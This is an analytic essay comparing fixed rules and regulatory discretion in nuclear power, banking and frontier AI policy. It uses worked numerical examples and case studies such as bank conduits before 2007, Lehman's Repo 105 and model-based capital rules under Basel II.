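# Rules versus discretion in regulating powerful technologies: lessons from nuclear power and finance for advanced AI

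## What rules and discretion mean, and how reactors and banks are regulated

The question of rules versus discretion is how far a government should fix in advance what companies and officials must do, and how far it should let officials judge each case as it comes. It is a long-standing question in law, economics and public administration, and it is most pressing where one failure can harm many people who had no part in causing it. Governments have used both methods, usually mixed, to regulate nuclear reactors and banks for more than half a century, and they now face the same choice over the most capable AI models.

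### Rules, principles and discretion

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature decided in advance what drivers must do, so a police officer with a radar gun can check compliance with little judgement. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. It states a general aim, and an officer or a court decides what that requires of a particular driver on a particular road. Lawyers often call this a "standard", but engineers use that word for detailed technical specifications, so "principle" is less confusing. Many real requirements fall somewhere between the two. For example, a law might set a limit of 55 and also require drivers to slow down in fog, without saying by how much.

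Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates two questions: how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour, and whether lawmakers supply that detail beforehand or a court supplies it after someone has acted. If a legislature published forty speed limits for different roads, vehicles and weather, the law would be complicated but still a rule. The "reasonable speed" law would still be a principle even if a judge applied it crudely, by looking only at whether the road was wet.

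Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a particular case. Officials can use judgement in writing a requirement (someone chose 55 over 50 or 60), in finding a breach, and in deciding whether to act on it. EBSCO's *Discretion*, a reference article on criminal justice, gives the example of police officers who weigh the situation before arresting someone for public drunkenness. Officers may decide against an arrest even when the offence is clear.

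A precisely worded rule mostly reduces the judgement needed to find a breach. An officer who clocks a car at 62 knows the driver broke the 55 limit, but can still let the driver go. If officers stop only the drivers they dislike, the limit in practice lets them stop anyone they choose on a fast road. A vague law, meanwhile, can leave officers with no choice. If the law bans only "unreasonable" speeds, a police chief could still order officers to treat every speed above 65 as unreasonable and ticket every such driver.

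Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power when it has grounds to do so. Legislatures can narrow this choice by writing that an official "shall" act instead of "may" act. Such a rule binds the regulator, unlike a speed limit, which binds drivers. A country can easily have strict rules for companies and almost none for the officials who enforce them.

### Means, measured outcomes and management

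Regulators must also choose what a requirement covers. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a classification that the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* adapted in 2018 for industries with serious hazards.

Some requirements specify what a firm must do, such as fitting a particular type of valve or inspecting equipment at a set interval. An inspector can check these quickly, but the regulator has to know beforehand that the valve reduces the danger. Other requirements specify a result to be measured, such as a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions or proof that everyone can leave a building within a set time. With these, the firm chooses its own method, and the regulator needs a measurement it can trust.

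Regulators can also require a firm to manage its own risks. The firm must study its hazards, write a plan to control them, carry out the plan and revise it at intervals. The regulator then oversees how the firm reasons about risk as well as its equipment. The National Academies class safety cases as this type of requirement. A safety case is the operator's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

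Some duties are broader, and are principles in the terms used above. For example, American employers must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. This duty does not require a particular valve, measurement or plan, and it works largely through the threat of penalties.

A rule of any of these types can be precise or vague. "Install adequate ventilation" is a vague rule about means, while "Revise the hazard analysis every twelve months" is a precise rule about management, although an inspector can check the date on the document far more easily than the quality of the analysis. Everyday labels obscure these distinctions. The National Academies point out that some professionals use "performance-based" to mean limits on measured outcomes and others use it to mean management requirements, so two people can agree that regulation should be performance-based and want different things.

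A regulator can enforce a requirement by requiring approval before an activity starts, inspecting the activity while it goes on, or responding to complaints and accidents. Reactor regulators rely heavily on prior approval and inspection.

### Nuclear reactors

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a commercial power reactor. The general test is a principle, which requires the NRC to find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024) describes this phrase as the basis of all the agency's reactor licensing. Many detailed regulations sit under the principle. According to the NRC's *Safety Review*, the applicant submits a safety analysis report on the design, and NRC staff compare the design with those regulations. An operating licence lasts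 up to 40 years, and the agency can renew it for up to 20 more at a time.

Much of the review depends on the design basis, the set of accidents and natural events that a reactor must withstand. A typical list includes the sudden break of a large cooling pipe and an earthquake of a stated strength at the site. For each event, the applicant must show by analysis that the safety systems would keep the fuel cool and the radioactive material contained. Drawing up the list takes judgement about what could happen, but complying with it is largely a matter of engineering calculation. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53*, has one section of safety criteria for design-basis accidents and another for the other events on which a licence is based.

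Engineers use a second tool, probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate how often accidents will occur. They build the estimate from the failure rates of parts and people. Take an invented and much simplified plant, whose core overheats if outside power fails and both backup generators then fail to start. Suppose outside power fails once in 20 years and each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the two generators fail independently, the expected frequency of overheating is

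0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year,

or once in 200,000 years. Now suppose that contaminated fuel also disables both generators together once in 1,000 attempts. The frequency becomes roughly

0.05 × (0.0001 + 0.001) = 0.000055 per year,

or once in about 18,000 years. The arithmetic is easy. Nearly all the difficulty lies in thinking of the contaminated fuel and putting a number on it. A regulator who compares such an estimate with a fixed limit has a precise test with a good deal of judgement inside it.

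The NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) describes an oversight programme for licensed plants that combines numerical measures with judgement at almost every step. Since 1977 the agency has stationed resident inspectors at each plant, who live nearby and have offices on site. Specialists make another 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant every year. Inspectors choose what to sample based on risk, past experience and the regulations. Every three months the plant also submits performance indicators, which the NRC compares with set thresholds. The agency grades indicators and inspection findings by colour, from green (little or no effect on safety) through white and yellow to red, and inspects a plant more intensively if it falls below the thresholds. The NRC publishes the results.

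The plant must correct its safety problems promptly, but sanctions are optional. The NRC "may" impose them on a company that breaks the regulations. The NRC's options range from a notice of violation to a shutdown order, according to the policy website PolicyRisk.

The NRC is now rewriting much of this system under Executive Order 14300, which is meant to speed up reactor licensing. In a letter to the agency's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision, and noted that the NRC had already changed its oversight programme. A broad overhaul of the licensing and oversight regulations was still a proposal in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The first major change to become final, in October, is narrower and lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration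 reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

One of the pending proposals would replace a principle with rules. Plants must currently keep radiation doses under numerical limits and, beyond that, "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators and inspectors have to work out case by case how much further reduction is reasonable, given the job, the cost and the technology. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the requirements that put this principle into effect with a graded system of defined thresholds. In its letter, the committee calls the change particularly concerning and asks the agency to explain how the new framework would still provide adequate protection.

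### Banks

Bank regulators worry more about losses than about a single accident. A bank lends out money that it mostly owes to its depositors and lenders. Its capital is the part it does not owe to anyone, chiefly the shareholders' stake, and absorbs losses first. A bank with $200 of loans and $12 of capital can lose $12 before it owes more than it owns.

The central rule is a minimum capital ratio: loss-absorbing funds divided by assets, usually after weighting the assets by risk. Regulators assign each type of asset a risk weight, with higher weights for assets that they consider more likely to lose value. Suppose a bank holds 100 of loans to companies, weighted at 100%, and 100 of mortgages, weighted at 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are

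(100 × 100%) + (100 × 50%) = 150.

If the minimum ratio is 8%, the bank needs 12 of capital, which is 8% of 150. The weights and the minimum come from the first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement. Later versions add more categories and requirements, but the calculation has the same form. In Coglianese's classification, the minimum ratio is a requirement on a measured outcome, since the bank may reach it by raising capital, lending less, or holding different assets. For example, if the bank sold the company loans and bought mortgages with the money, it would need only 8 of capital.

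That last option is harmless if the new mortgages really are half as risky as the old loans. If they are not, the bank has cut its requirement without cutting its risk. Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the risk stays much the same.

The ratio depends on what the loans are worth, which is often a matter of opinion. Suppose the bank has exactly 12 of capital and some of its company borrowers get into trouble. If the bank records a loss of 5, its capital falls to 7 and its risk-weighted assets to 145, so its ratio drops from 8% to about 4.8%. If the managers expect the borrowers to recover and record no loss on the same loans, the ratio stays at 8%.

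This is one reason regulators also send in examiners, who read loan files, question managers and test whether the bank's own controls work. Their work is the core of supervision, the continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand information and press for changes. In the United States, examiners give the bank an overall rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), with separate marks for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market movements. Some of these marks rest partly on figures, but the mark for management is mostly a judgement about people and how they run the bank. A poor rating can mean more frequent examinations, higher deposit-insurance premiums and trouble getting a merger approved.

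The ratings are confidential. A bank's directors learn its rating but may not publish it, partly because news of a bad one could set off a run by depositors. Outsiders can look up the colour of a finding at a nuclear plant but not a bank's rating, so they have much less evidence for judging whether bank examiners were too soft or too harsh.

### Frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, and a government that wants to regulate one has to decide how much to specify. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a principle that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and of a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum, and the best point on it depends on the requirement. Writing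 a good rule requires a fairly stable product with well-understood dangers, but Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, stress that AI models have a vast range of uses and change quickly. A ban on using race as an input, for instance, can fail to prevent discrimination if a model picks up the same pattern from postal codes. They accept that a narrow product such as an AI-assisted car brake could face the same test as any other brake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that most human activities, unlike reading medical scans, have no agreed measure of good performance against which to test an AI system.

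Even deciding which models to cover raises a problem like the one bank regulators have with risk weights. Several laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Computation is measurable, but Schuett and colleagues note that it is only a stand-in for capability, which is itself only a stand-in for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Bank regulators can check a risk weight against decades of recorded loan losses, but regulators of frontier models have only a few years of incidents, and the models have changed a great deal in that time.

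## When a fixed rule should beat a regulator's judgement

A fixed rule can do better than even a competent regulator's judgement. It may cost less to apply, stop companies from counting on leniency, or do less damage than a biased official. Each advantage holds only in some cases, and simple arithmetic helps to identify them.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

Kaplow (1992) points out in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create than a principle, because officials must study the activity and settle the details before anyone acts. A principle costs more to apply, because each company has to work out what it means for its own plans, and an inspector or a court may have to work it out again afterwards.

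Suppose a regulator spends $1,000,000 on writing a rule, and each case under it then costs $1,000. A principle costs only $100,000 to write but $10,000 per case. For n cases the totals are

rule: 1,000,000 + 1,000n

principle: 100,000 + 10,000n

The rule costs $900,000 more at the start and saves $9,000 per case, so the two break even at 900,000 ÷ 9,000 = 100 cases. The principle is cheaper for 20 cases, at $300,000 against $1,020,000, while the rule is cheaper for 1,000 cases, at $2 million against $10.1 million.

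In this calculation, a "case" is any occasion on which someone has to work out what the law requires, even if no official hears of it. A speed limit therefore passes 100 cases almost at once, while a law that covers a handful of AI developers might take years. The rule also has to last long enough to justify the work of writing it, which takes five years at 20 cases a year. If the technology changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule every two years, it never reaches that point. Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation of frontier AI start mostly with principles and become more rule-based over time. The calculation supports this recommendation as long as safety practices are new and a detailed rule would soon be out of date.

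These totals leave out how people behave. Kaplow argues that companies are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply, before they act, what it requires. Under a principle they have to guess, and some will guess wrong. This favours the rule, provided it requires the right thing.

A fixed rule often achieves its purpose only roughly. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver compared three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying. The law could ground every pilot at 60, ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or set out long tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. Everyone understands the age limit and can apply it in seconds, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some dangerous younger ones in the air. The tables might sort pilots more accurately, but they would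 be hard to use. Exceptions to the age limit could keep very fit 60-year-olds flying, but officials would have to process the requests, which can take up much of the time the rule saved.

The United States had chosen an age limit of 60 for airline pilots in 1959. By the early 1980s between 500 and 1,000 pilots reached that age each year, and under a vaguer test many of them could have demanded a hearing. The aviation regulator avoided that expense by refusing every request for an exemption. But retired pilots had to be replaced, and the pilots' union put the cost of training each replacement at $250,000. A medical panel found no convincing evidence for 60 or any other particular age, but it also found no test that predicted failing ability well enough to replace the age limit. Diver thought the balance was very close but favoured keeping the rule.

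Diver also defended the very vague test for opening a national bank. The Comptroller of the Currency, the official who grants the charters, weighed factors such as the community's needs and the founders' character. One central office handled all the applications, only about 120 a year, and a new bank's prospects depended on local conditions that a formula would probably miss.

This second defence is less convincing. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Diver takes the swings as a sign of how much economic conditions can change, but the last jump also followed a policy shift towards more competition. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on who held the office and when. A Senate committee also complained that the Comptroller's own reviewers often disagreed. A comparison of administrative costs leaves out both problems.

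### Why good decisions can add up to a bad policy

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argue for rules on the grounds that people can predict what officials with discretion will do, and act on the prediction. This problem arises even when officials want what is best for everyone and know exactly what their actions will do. The argument does not depend on administrative cost.

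"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where nobody should build. If houses stand there anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. If they had known that the government would not build levees, they would have built somewhere else. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

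Bank rescues work in much the same way. A hypothetical bank earns $5 million from safe lending. Risky lending earns it $8 million nine times in ten, but one time in ten the bank fails. If the government lets it fail, the owners lose $50 million, and the total damage to the country, including the owners' loss, is $100 million. A rescue costs taxpayers $40 million and spares the owners their loss.

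Once the bank has failed, the official compares 100 with 40 and rescues it. That is the right decision, and any sensible official would make it. But the bank's managers can do the same sum in advance. If they expect a rescue, risky lending is worth

0.9 × 8 = 7.2

to the owners, which beats 5, so they take the risk. The country as a whole gets

7.2 − (0.1 × 40) = 3.2.

Now suppose the law forbids rescues and the managers believe it. Risky lending is worth only 7.2 − (0.1 × 50) = 2.2 to the owners, so they lend safely, and the country gets 5. That is more than the 3.2 it gets when an official free to grant rescues decides well every time, and the official bound by the law never has to refuse one.

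Looking further ahead would not help the official, because the bank has already made its loans by the time it fails. In Kydland and Prescott's general version, someone who decides late leaves out how the expected decision influenced what people did earlier. This is harmless only if people's earlier choices did not depend on what they expected, or if those choices made no difference to society. Economists call the problem time inconsistency. *Time Consistency*, an online primer from Money and Banking, applies it to bank safety regulation as well as to monetary and tax policy.

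A threat to shut something down has the same weakness. A regulator might tell every reactor owner to install an upgrade by a certain date or close. It can close one plant if its owner misses the date, but if all the owners miss it, closing their plants would leave a region short of electricity, and a reasonable official would grant more time. Each owner can foresee this, and has less reason to hurry the more the others delay. A regulator could face the same problem with an AI model that many businesses rely on.

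Time inconsistency can also make officials too harsh. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies in the 1970s held back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls later. Once a company has drilled a well or built a reactor, officials can demand more from it without losing the investment already made. Companies that foresee this may not build. A binding rule can therefore protect the regulated company as well as the public.

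### Escape clauses and reputation

One objection to fixed rules is that nobody can write one for every emergency. Suppose there is also a probability p that a panic elsewhere sinks the invented bank, however carefully it lends. In a panic, the ban on rescues costs the country 100, while a rescue would cost 40. The ban therefore loses 60p on average and gains 1.8 by keeping the bank's lending safe (5 instead of 3.2), so it is worth having only if p is below 3%.

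If panics are more common than that, the law needs an escape clause, such as "no rescues except in a general panic". But an official has to decide whether there is a panic. When a bank fails through its own recklessness, the official still faces a cost of 100 without a rescue and 40 with one, and so has a strong reason to call the failure a panic. If bankers expect this, they go back to the risky lending that the rule was meant to prevent. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could pass policy rules that take effect only after two years, which would stop officials from changing them on impulse. They also want rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations", but someone would again have to decide what counts as an emergency.

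One option is to let officials depart from a rule only if they can prove to an outside body that there is an emergency. World trade rules do something similar, according to *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017). A government may set any tariff it likes below a negotiated cap, but to exceed the cap it must submit to a costly check that circumstances justify it. Up to a point, the expense is useful because it discourages weak claims. This approach is harder to apply to banks, because a run can destroy a bank in a weekend, before an outside body has established who was at fault.

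An official might also manage without a binding rule by building a reputation for toughness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that if the same situation keeps recurring and people care enough about the future, an official can keep promises because breaking one would destroy trust in the next. Reputation works better when outsiders can see what the official did. In Stokey's example, a central bank chooses between fixing its exchange rate and controlling money growth. The public can check the exchange rate directly but has to infer money growth from inflation, so it can mistake bad luck for a broken promise.

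By this reasoning, the US nuclear regulator can earn a reputation more easily than bank examiners can, because it publishes its inspection findings while examiners' ratings of banks are kept secret. Large failures are also rare in both industries, so an official may face only one in a career. An official who refuses a rescue then has to bear all the consequences for the benefit of successors.

Stokey suspects that many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from special interests, and she doubts that time inconsistency explains most of the worst ones. She models a government that is sometimes far-sighted and sometimes short-sighted, and finds that a simple rule helps if the short-sighted kind is likely enough. A well-designed rule restrains the short-sighted government a good deal while changing the far-sighted one's policy only slightly.

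### Weighing a biased official against a rule that fits badly

A simple model shows how biased a regulator must be before a fixed rule is the better choice. Suppose a regulator must set capital requirements for many banks. Half need a ratio of 9% and half need 15%, but whoever writes the rule cannot tell which are which. The loss from each mistake is the square of the error, so an error of 3 percentage points is nine times as bad as an error of 1 point.

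The best single requirement is the average, 12%. It is 3 points off for every bank, so the average loss is 3², or 9. In general, if the right answer has variance V across cases, a rule set at the average has an average loss of V. If the rule writer also misjudges the average by m points, the average loss rises to V + m².

An official who looks at each bank can tell the two kinds apart, but not perfectly. The official's decision differs from the right answer by a steady bias b, such as a habit of leniency, plus a random slip e that averages zero and has variance s. The average loss is the average of

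(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e².

The middle term averages out to zero and the last one averages s, so the official loses b² + s. Discretion is better than the rule when

V > b² + s.

Let V be 9, as above, and let the official's slips be 2 points, up or down equally often, so that s is 4. If the official is too lenient by 1 point, half the requirements are 3 points too low and half are 1 point too high. The average loss is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, which is better than the rule's 9. If the official is too lenient by 3 points, half the requirements are 5 points too low and half are 1 point too low. The average loss is then (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13, which is worse than the rule's. The losses are equal when the official's leniency, b, is the square root of 5, or about 2.2 points.

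Better data and training reduce random error (s) but may not reduce bias (b). An official with a bias of 3 points and no random error would still have a loss of 9, the same as the crude rule. Disagreement among the Comptroller's reviewers is evidence about s, since when two reviewers disagree about an application, at least one must be wrong. Bias is harder to detect because a whole office can be lenient in the same way. Field studies of inspectors and auditors have tried to measure the value of their judgement.

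Schuett and colleagues make qualitative assumptions about these quantities. They assume that the risks of frontier AI are changing fast and are poorly understood, so any fixed rule is likely to require the wrong thing. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, which in the model means a large s. They still favour principles because they think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and they want governments to build up expertise urgently. Someone who thought regulators were very easy to mislead or influence could accept most of these premises and still prefer rules.

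Governments can also limit an official's discretion without removing it. Economists study this as a problem of delegation, in which someone hands a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. Leaving out the random slips, the official who is too lenient by 3 points sets 6% for the banks that need 9% and 12% for those that need 15%, for an average loss of 9. With a legal minimum of 9%, the first group gets exactly what it needs and the second is still 3 points short, so the average loss falls to 4.5, half that of either the fixed rule or the unrestrained official. Bank regulation has roughly this form, with a minimum ratio for everyone and supervisors who can press for more.

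Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* examines when to add an escape clause to such a limit. The agent in their model tends to do too much, so the limit is a ceiling. If checking the agent's information is cheap enough, the best arrangement lets the agent either act freely below the ceiling or ask for a check and then do whatever the facts justify. If checking is expensive, it can be better to require it only for a middle range of actions.

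### Firms that adapt, officials who learn and catastrophic losses

The model leaves out how banks respond to the rule. Under a flat 12% requirement, the safer banks can take on more risk without having to hold more capital. If they take on enough to need 15%, like the riskier banks, the average loss is still 9, but every bank is now short of capital. If all the banks take on enough risk to need 18%, the loss is 36. Kaplow notes that people devise schemes to get round simple commands, and banks have often done so. Companies can also influence officials by hiding information or lobbying, so V, b and s all depend partly on how companies respond.

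Officials also change with experience. If practice cuts the slips from 2 points to 1, s falls from 4 to 1, and the official with a 1-point bias loses only 2. The rule goes on losing 9 until someone rewrites it. But years of contact with the same companies may also make officials more sympathetic to them. If the bias grows from 1 point to 3 over the same period, the loss is 10 and the rule is better. What officials learn can also improve the rule, which is a reason to start with judgement and write the rule later.

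Squared error is a poor measure of disaster because it counts a requirement that is too low as no worse than one that is equally too high. Suppose that any bank at least 3 points short of what it needs collapses, at an extra loss of 100. Under the 12% rule, half the banks collapse and the average loss is 9 + 50 = 59. An unbiased official is never more than 2 points off, so the average loss stays at 4. But an official biased one point towards leniency leaves banks 3 points short half the time, and the average loss is 5 + 50 = 55.

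A strict rule of 15% for every bank leads to no collapses, but it loses 18 because it wastes money on the safer banks. That loss is much larger than under the unbiased official, though much smaller than under the slightly lenient one. When one kind of error is catastrophic, even a small bias can determine whether a rule or an official's judgement works better, so it can make sense to accept a rule that is plainly too strict for most of the people under it. Grounding every airline pilot at 60 is an example.

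The strict rule is safe only if no bank needs more than 15%. If some turn out to need 20%, the rule leaves them 5 points short, and they collapse even though they fully comply.

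## How firms meet the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose

A bank can also end up short of capital because it has changed what the rule measures without reducing its risk. Regulators want to limit risk, but nobody can measure it directly, so they write rules about something that usually goes with it, such as the type of a loan, its place in the accounts or the computation that went into an AI model. Once a company's costs depend on this proxy, the company has a reason to change the proxy to lower those costs. Doing so may also reduce the risk, but when it does not, it is called regulatory arbitrage.

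Compliance that serves a rule's purpose can be hard to distinguish on paper from compliance that defeats it. If a bank sells its loans outright to an insurer, it can rightly hold less capital because the insurer will bear any losses. If the bank also promises to buy the loans back at full price, it has kept the risk and should still hold the capital. An examiner has to work out who would pay if the loans went bad, which may depend on an obscure clause in a contract.

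### Loans that could come back to the bank

In the years before 2007, large banks moved loans and securities into conduits, companies that the banks set up and managed but kept off their own balance sheets. A conduit typically held assets that ran for three to five years. It funded them by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper, most of which fell due within 30 days, and repaid the old paper by selling new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted a very safe investment, so the bank behind the conduit guaranteed the paper.

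The amount of capital a bank needed depended on the type of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank promised to repay the paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank still held the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank promised to lend if the conduit could not sell new paper, but not if the assets were in default. Regulators treated this as cover for a temporary shortage of cash, and the first Basel Accord required no capital for a credit line of a year or less.

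For 100 of company loans, the requirement was therefore

on the balance sheet: 100 × 100% × 8% = 8

in a conduit with a short credit line: 100 × 0% × 8% = 0.

In 2004 American regulators began to count 10% of the credit line, which raised the second figure to 0.8. Banks needed a little capital even before then, because conduits typically also had a credit guarantee on 5 to 10% of their assets.

Now suppose the loans lose 5. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how the loss returned to the bank. Most contracts defined default as a downgrade below investment grade, or as a rate of late payments above a set level. Both change slowly, while half of the outstanding paper fell due within 28 days. At the first bad news, the money market funds could refuse to buy new paper. The bank then had to repay the old paper in full, because the assets did not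 yet count as in default. It was left with loans worth 95 for which it had paid 100, and the rules had required it to hold at most 0.8 of capital against the credit line to absorb that loss of 5.

Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006 to test whether banks set up conduits to save capital. Banks with less equity for their size had more commercial paper under liquidity guarantees. A bank with an equity ratio one standard deviation lower had more of this paper, by about 40% of the average. There was no such link for credit guarantees, which protected investors in almost the same way but saved no capital. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored one.

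The conduits' profits fit the same explanation. If shareholders' money cost 5 percentage points more than short-term debt, a bank that avoided an 8% capital requirement saved about 0.4% of the conduit's assets a year. Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, two of the few banks that published their income from conduits, earned about 0.1% of assets. This rough calculation suggests that the conduits would have lost money if the banks had needed full capital for them.

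The run began on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Outstanding conduit paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. By the end of 2008, no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted, and the holders of 97.5% of all conduit paper had got their money back. If the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, the banks and other sponsors bore nearly all of the losses, between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion.

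The American accounting standards board had tried to close this gap after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. It told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets unless an outsider had taken on the conduit's expected loss, meaning the average loss that past data predicted. For highly rated assets, that was about 0.1% of their value. Banks sold notes that covered the expected loss and kept the risk of anything worse. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and was left with less than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet.

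In July 2004, bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even when the banks' accounts included them. The market had been flat for three years while the rules were in doubt, but commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The banks exploited a weak rule, but regulators had reviewed it and chosen to keep most of the discount.

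### Lehman's loans that counted as sales

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used an accounting rule to make its debts look smaller. Lenders and rating agencies judged investment banks partly by their leverage, which is roughly assets divided by shareholders' equity. Lehman reported its leverage quarterly, so the figure mattered most on four days a year.

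Investment banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back soon, with interest. A repo has the form of a sale, but accountants normally treat it as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it must repay appears as a debt.

Lehman gave its lenders extra collateral so that it could record loans as sales, according to the bankruptcy examiner's report, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010). The American accounting standard let a company record a repo, a loan secured here by bonds, as a sale if it had given up control of the bonds. One sign of keeping control was that the company had received enough cash to buy substantially all of the same bonds elsewhere. Under the standard, cash worth 98% of the bonds was clearly enough. In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over bonds worth about 2% more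 than the cash. In a transaction it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of bonds for $100 of cash, and reasoned that $100 would not buy substantially all of $105 of bonds. Its lenders did not usually ask for the extra collateral.

The standard also required the bonds to be legally out of reach of Lehman's creditors. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would confirm this under American law, but the London firm Linklaters gave an opinion under English law. Lehman's American businesses therefore sent their bonds to its London company, which carried out the transactions.

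An invented firm has assets of 170, debts of 160 and equity of 10, so its leverage is 17. It hands over bonds worth 21 for 20 in cash and records a sale. Its right to buy the bonds back for less than they are worth counts as an asset of 1, so its total assets are still 170. It then uses the cash to pay off 20 of other debts, which reduces its assets to 150 and its leverage to 15. A few days into the new quarter, it borrows 20 and buys back the bonds, and its leverage returns to 17. If it had recorded the repo as a loan, the new debt of 20 would have replaced the debt it paid off, and its leverage would have stayed at 17.

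Lehman did this on a very large scale:

| End of quarter | Amount moved off the balance sheet | Published net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material in its working papers. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same bonds and largely the same lenders, and Valukas found almost no documents from the time that gave it any purpose other than improving the balance sheet. One senior executive called it "another drug we r on" in an email. Lehman had limited its use of Repo 105 to $25 billion at the end of a quarter, but used about twice that in early 2008.

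Valukas, the examiner, thought a court could find Lehman's published accounts materially misleading whether or not Lehman had complied with the accounting standard, a question he did not decide. Lehman had never disclosed the transactions, and its accounts said that it treated repos as loans. Its directors, the rating agencies and government regulators had not known about the transactions. A company can satisfy a detailed accounting rule and still break the principle that it must give investors a fair picture.

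### Banks that estimate their own risk

A regulator might try to prevent arbitrage by making the rule's measure of risk more accurate. The second Basel Accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, did this for bank loans. The old flat weight required as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for one to a sound company. The new accord let a large bank use its own statistical models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula turned that estimate into a risk weight without any judgement by an official, but the bank supplied the formula's most important number.

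Supervisors had to approve a bank's model before it could affect the bank's capital requirement, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the results in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data, mostly the largest, applied to use models.

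Regulators approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, over several years, which allowed an unusually good comparison. Suppose a machine maker borrows from two banks. One has approval to use its model for this kind of loan, and the other is still waiting. Both estimate the chance that the machine maker will default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affects how much capital it must hold. Behn and colleagues compared many such pairs, using the central bank's register of loans from 2008 to 2012. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not.

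They were also wrong. Where estimates affected capital, banks predicted on average that 1.8% of loans would default, and 2.6% did. For loans still awaiting approval, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The financial crisis cannot easily explain this, because both groups of loans went through it. The error was greatest among the loans that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. The following table divides the loans under the model-based rule into four equal groups, and shows the capital needed for 100 of lending without collateral:

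| Loans by predicted risk | Capital based on banks' predictions | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Safest quarter | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Second quarter | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Third quarter | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Riskiest quarter | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Across all the loans, the requirement for the part without collateral would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had reflected actual defaults.

How deliberate this was is less clear. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same borrower, as would be expected if they were trying to save capital. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the model-based rule, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. But the researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They also found no sudden cut in the estimates when existing loans moved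 to the new rule, and the problem came mainly from new loans.

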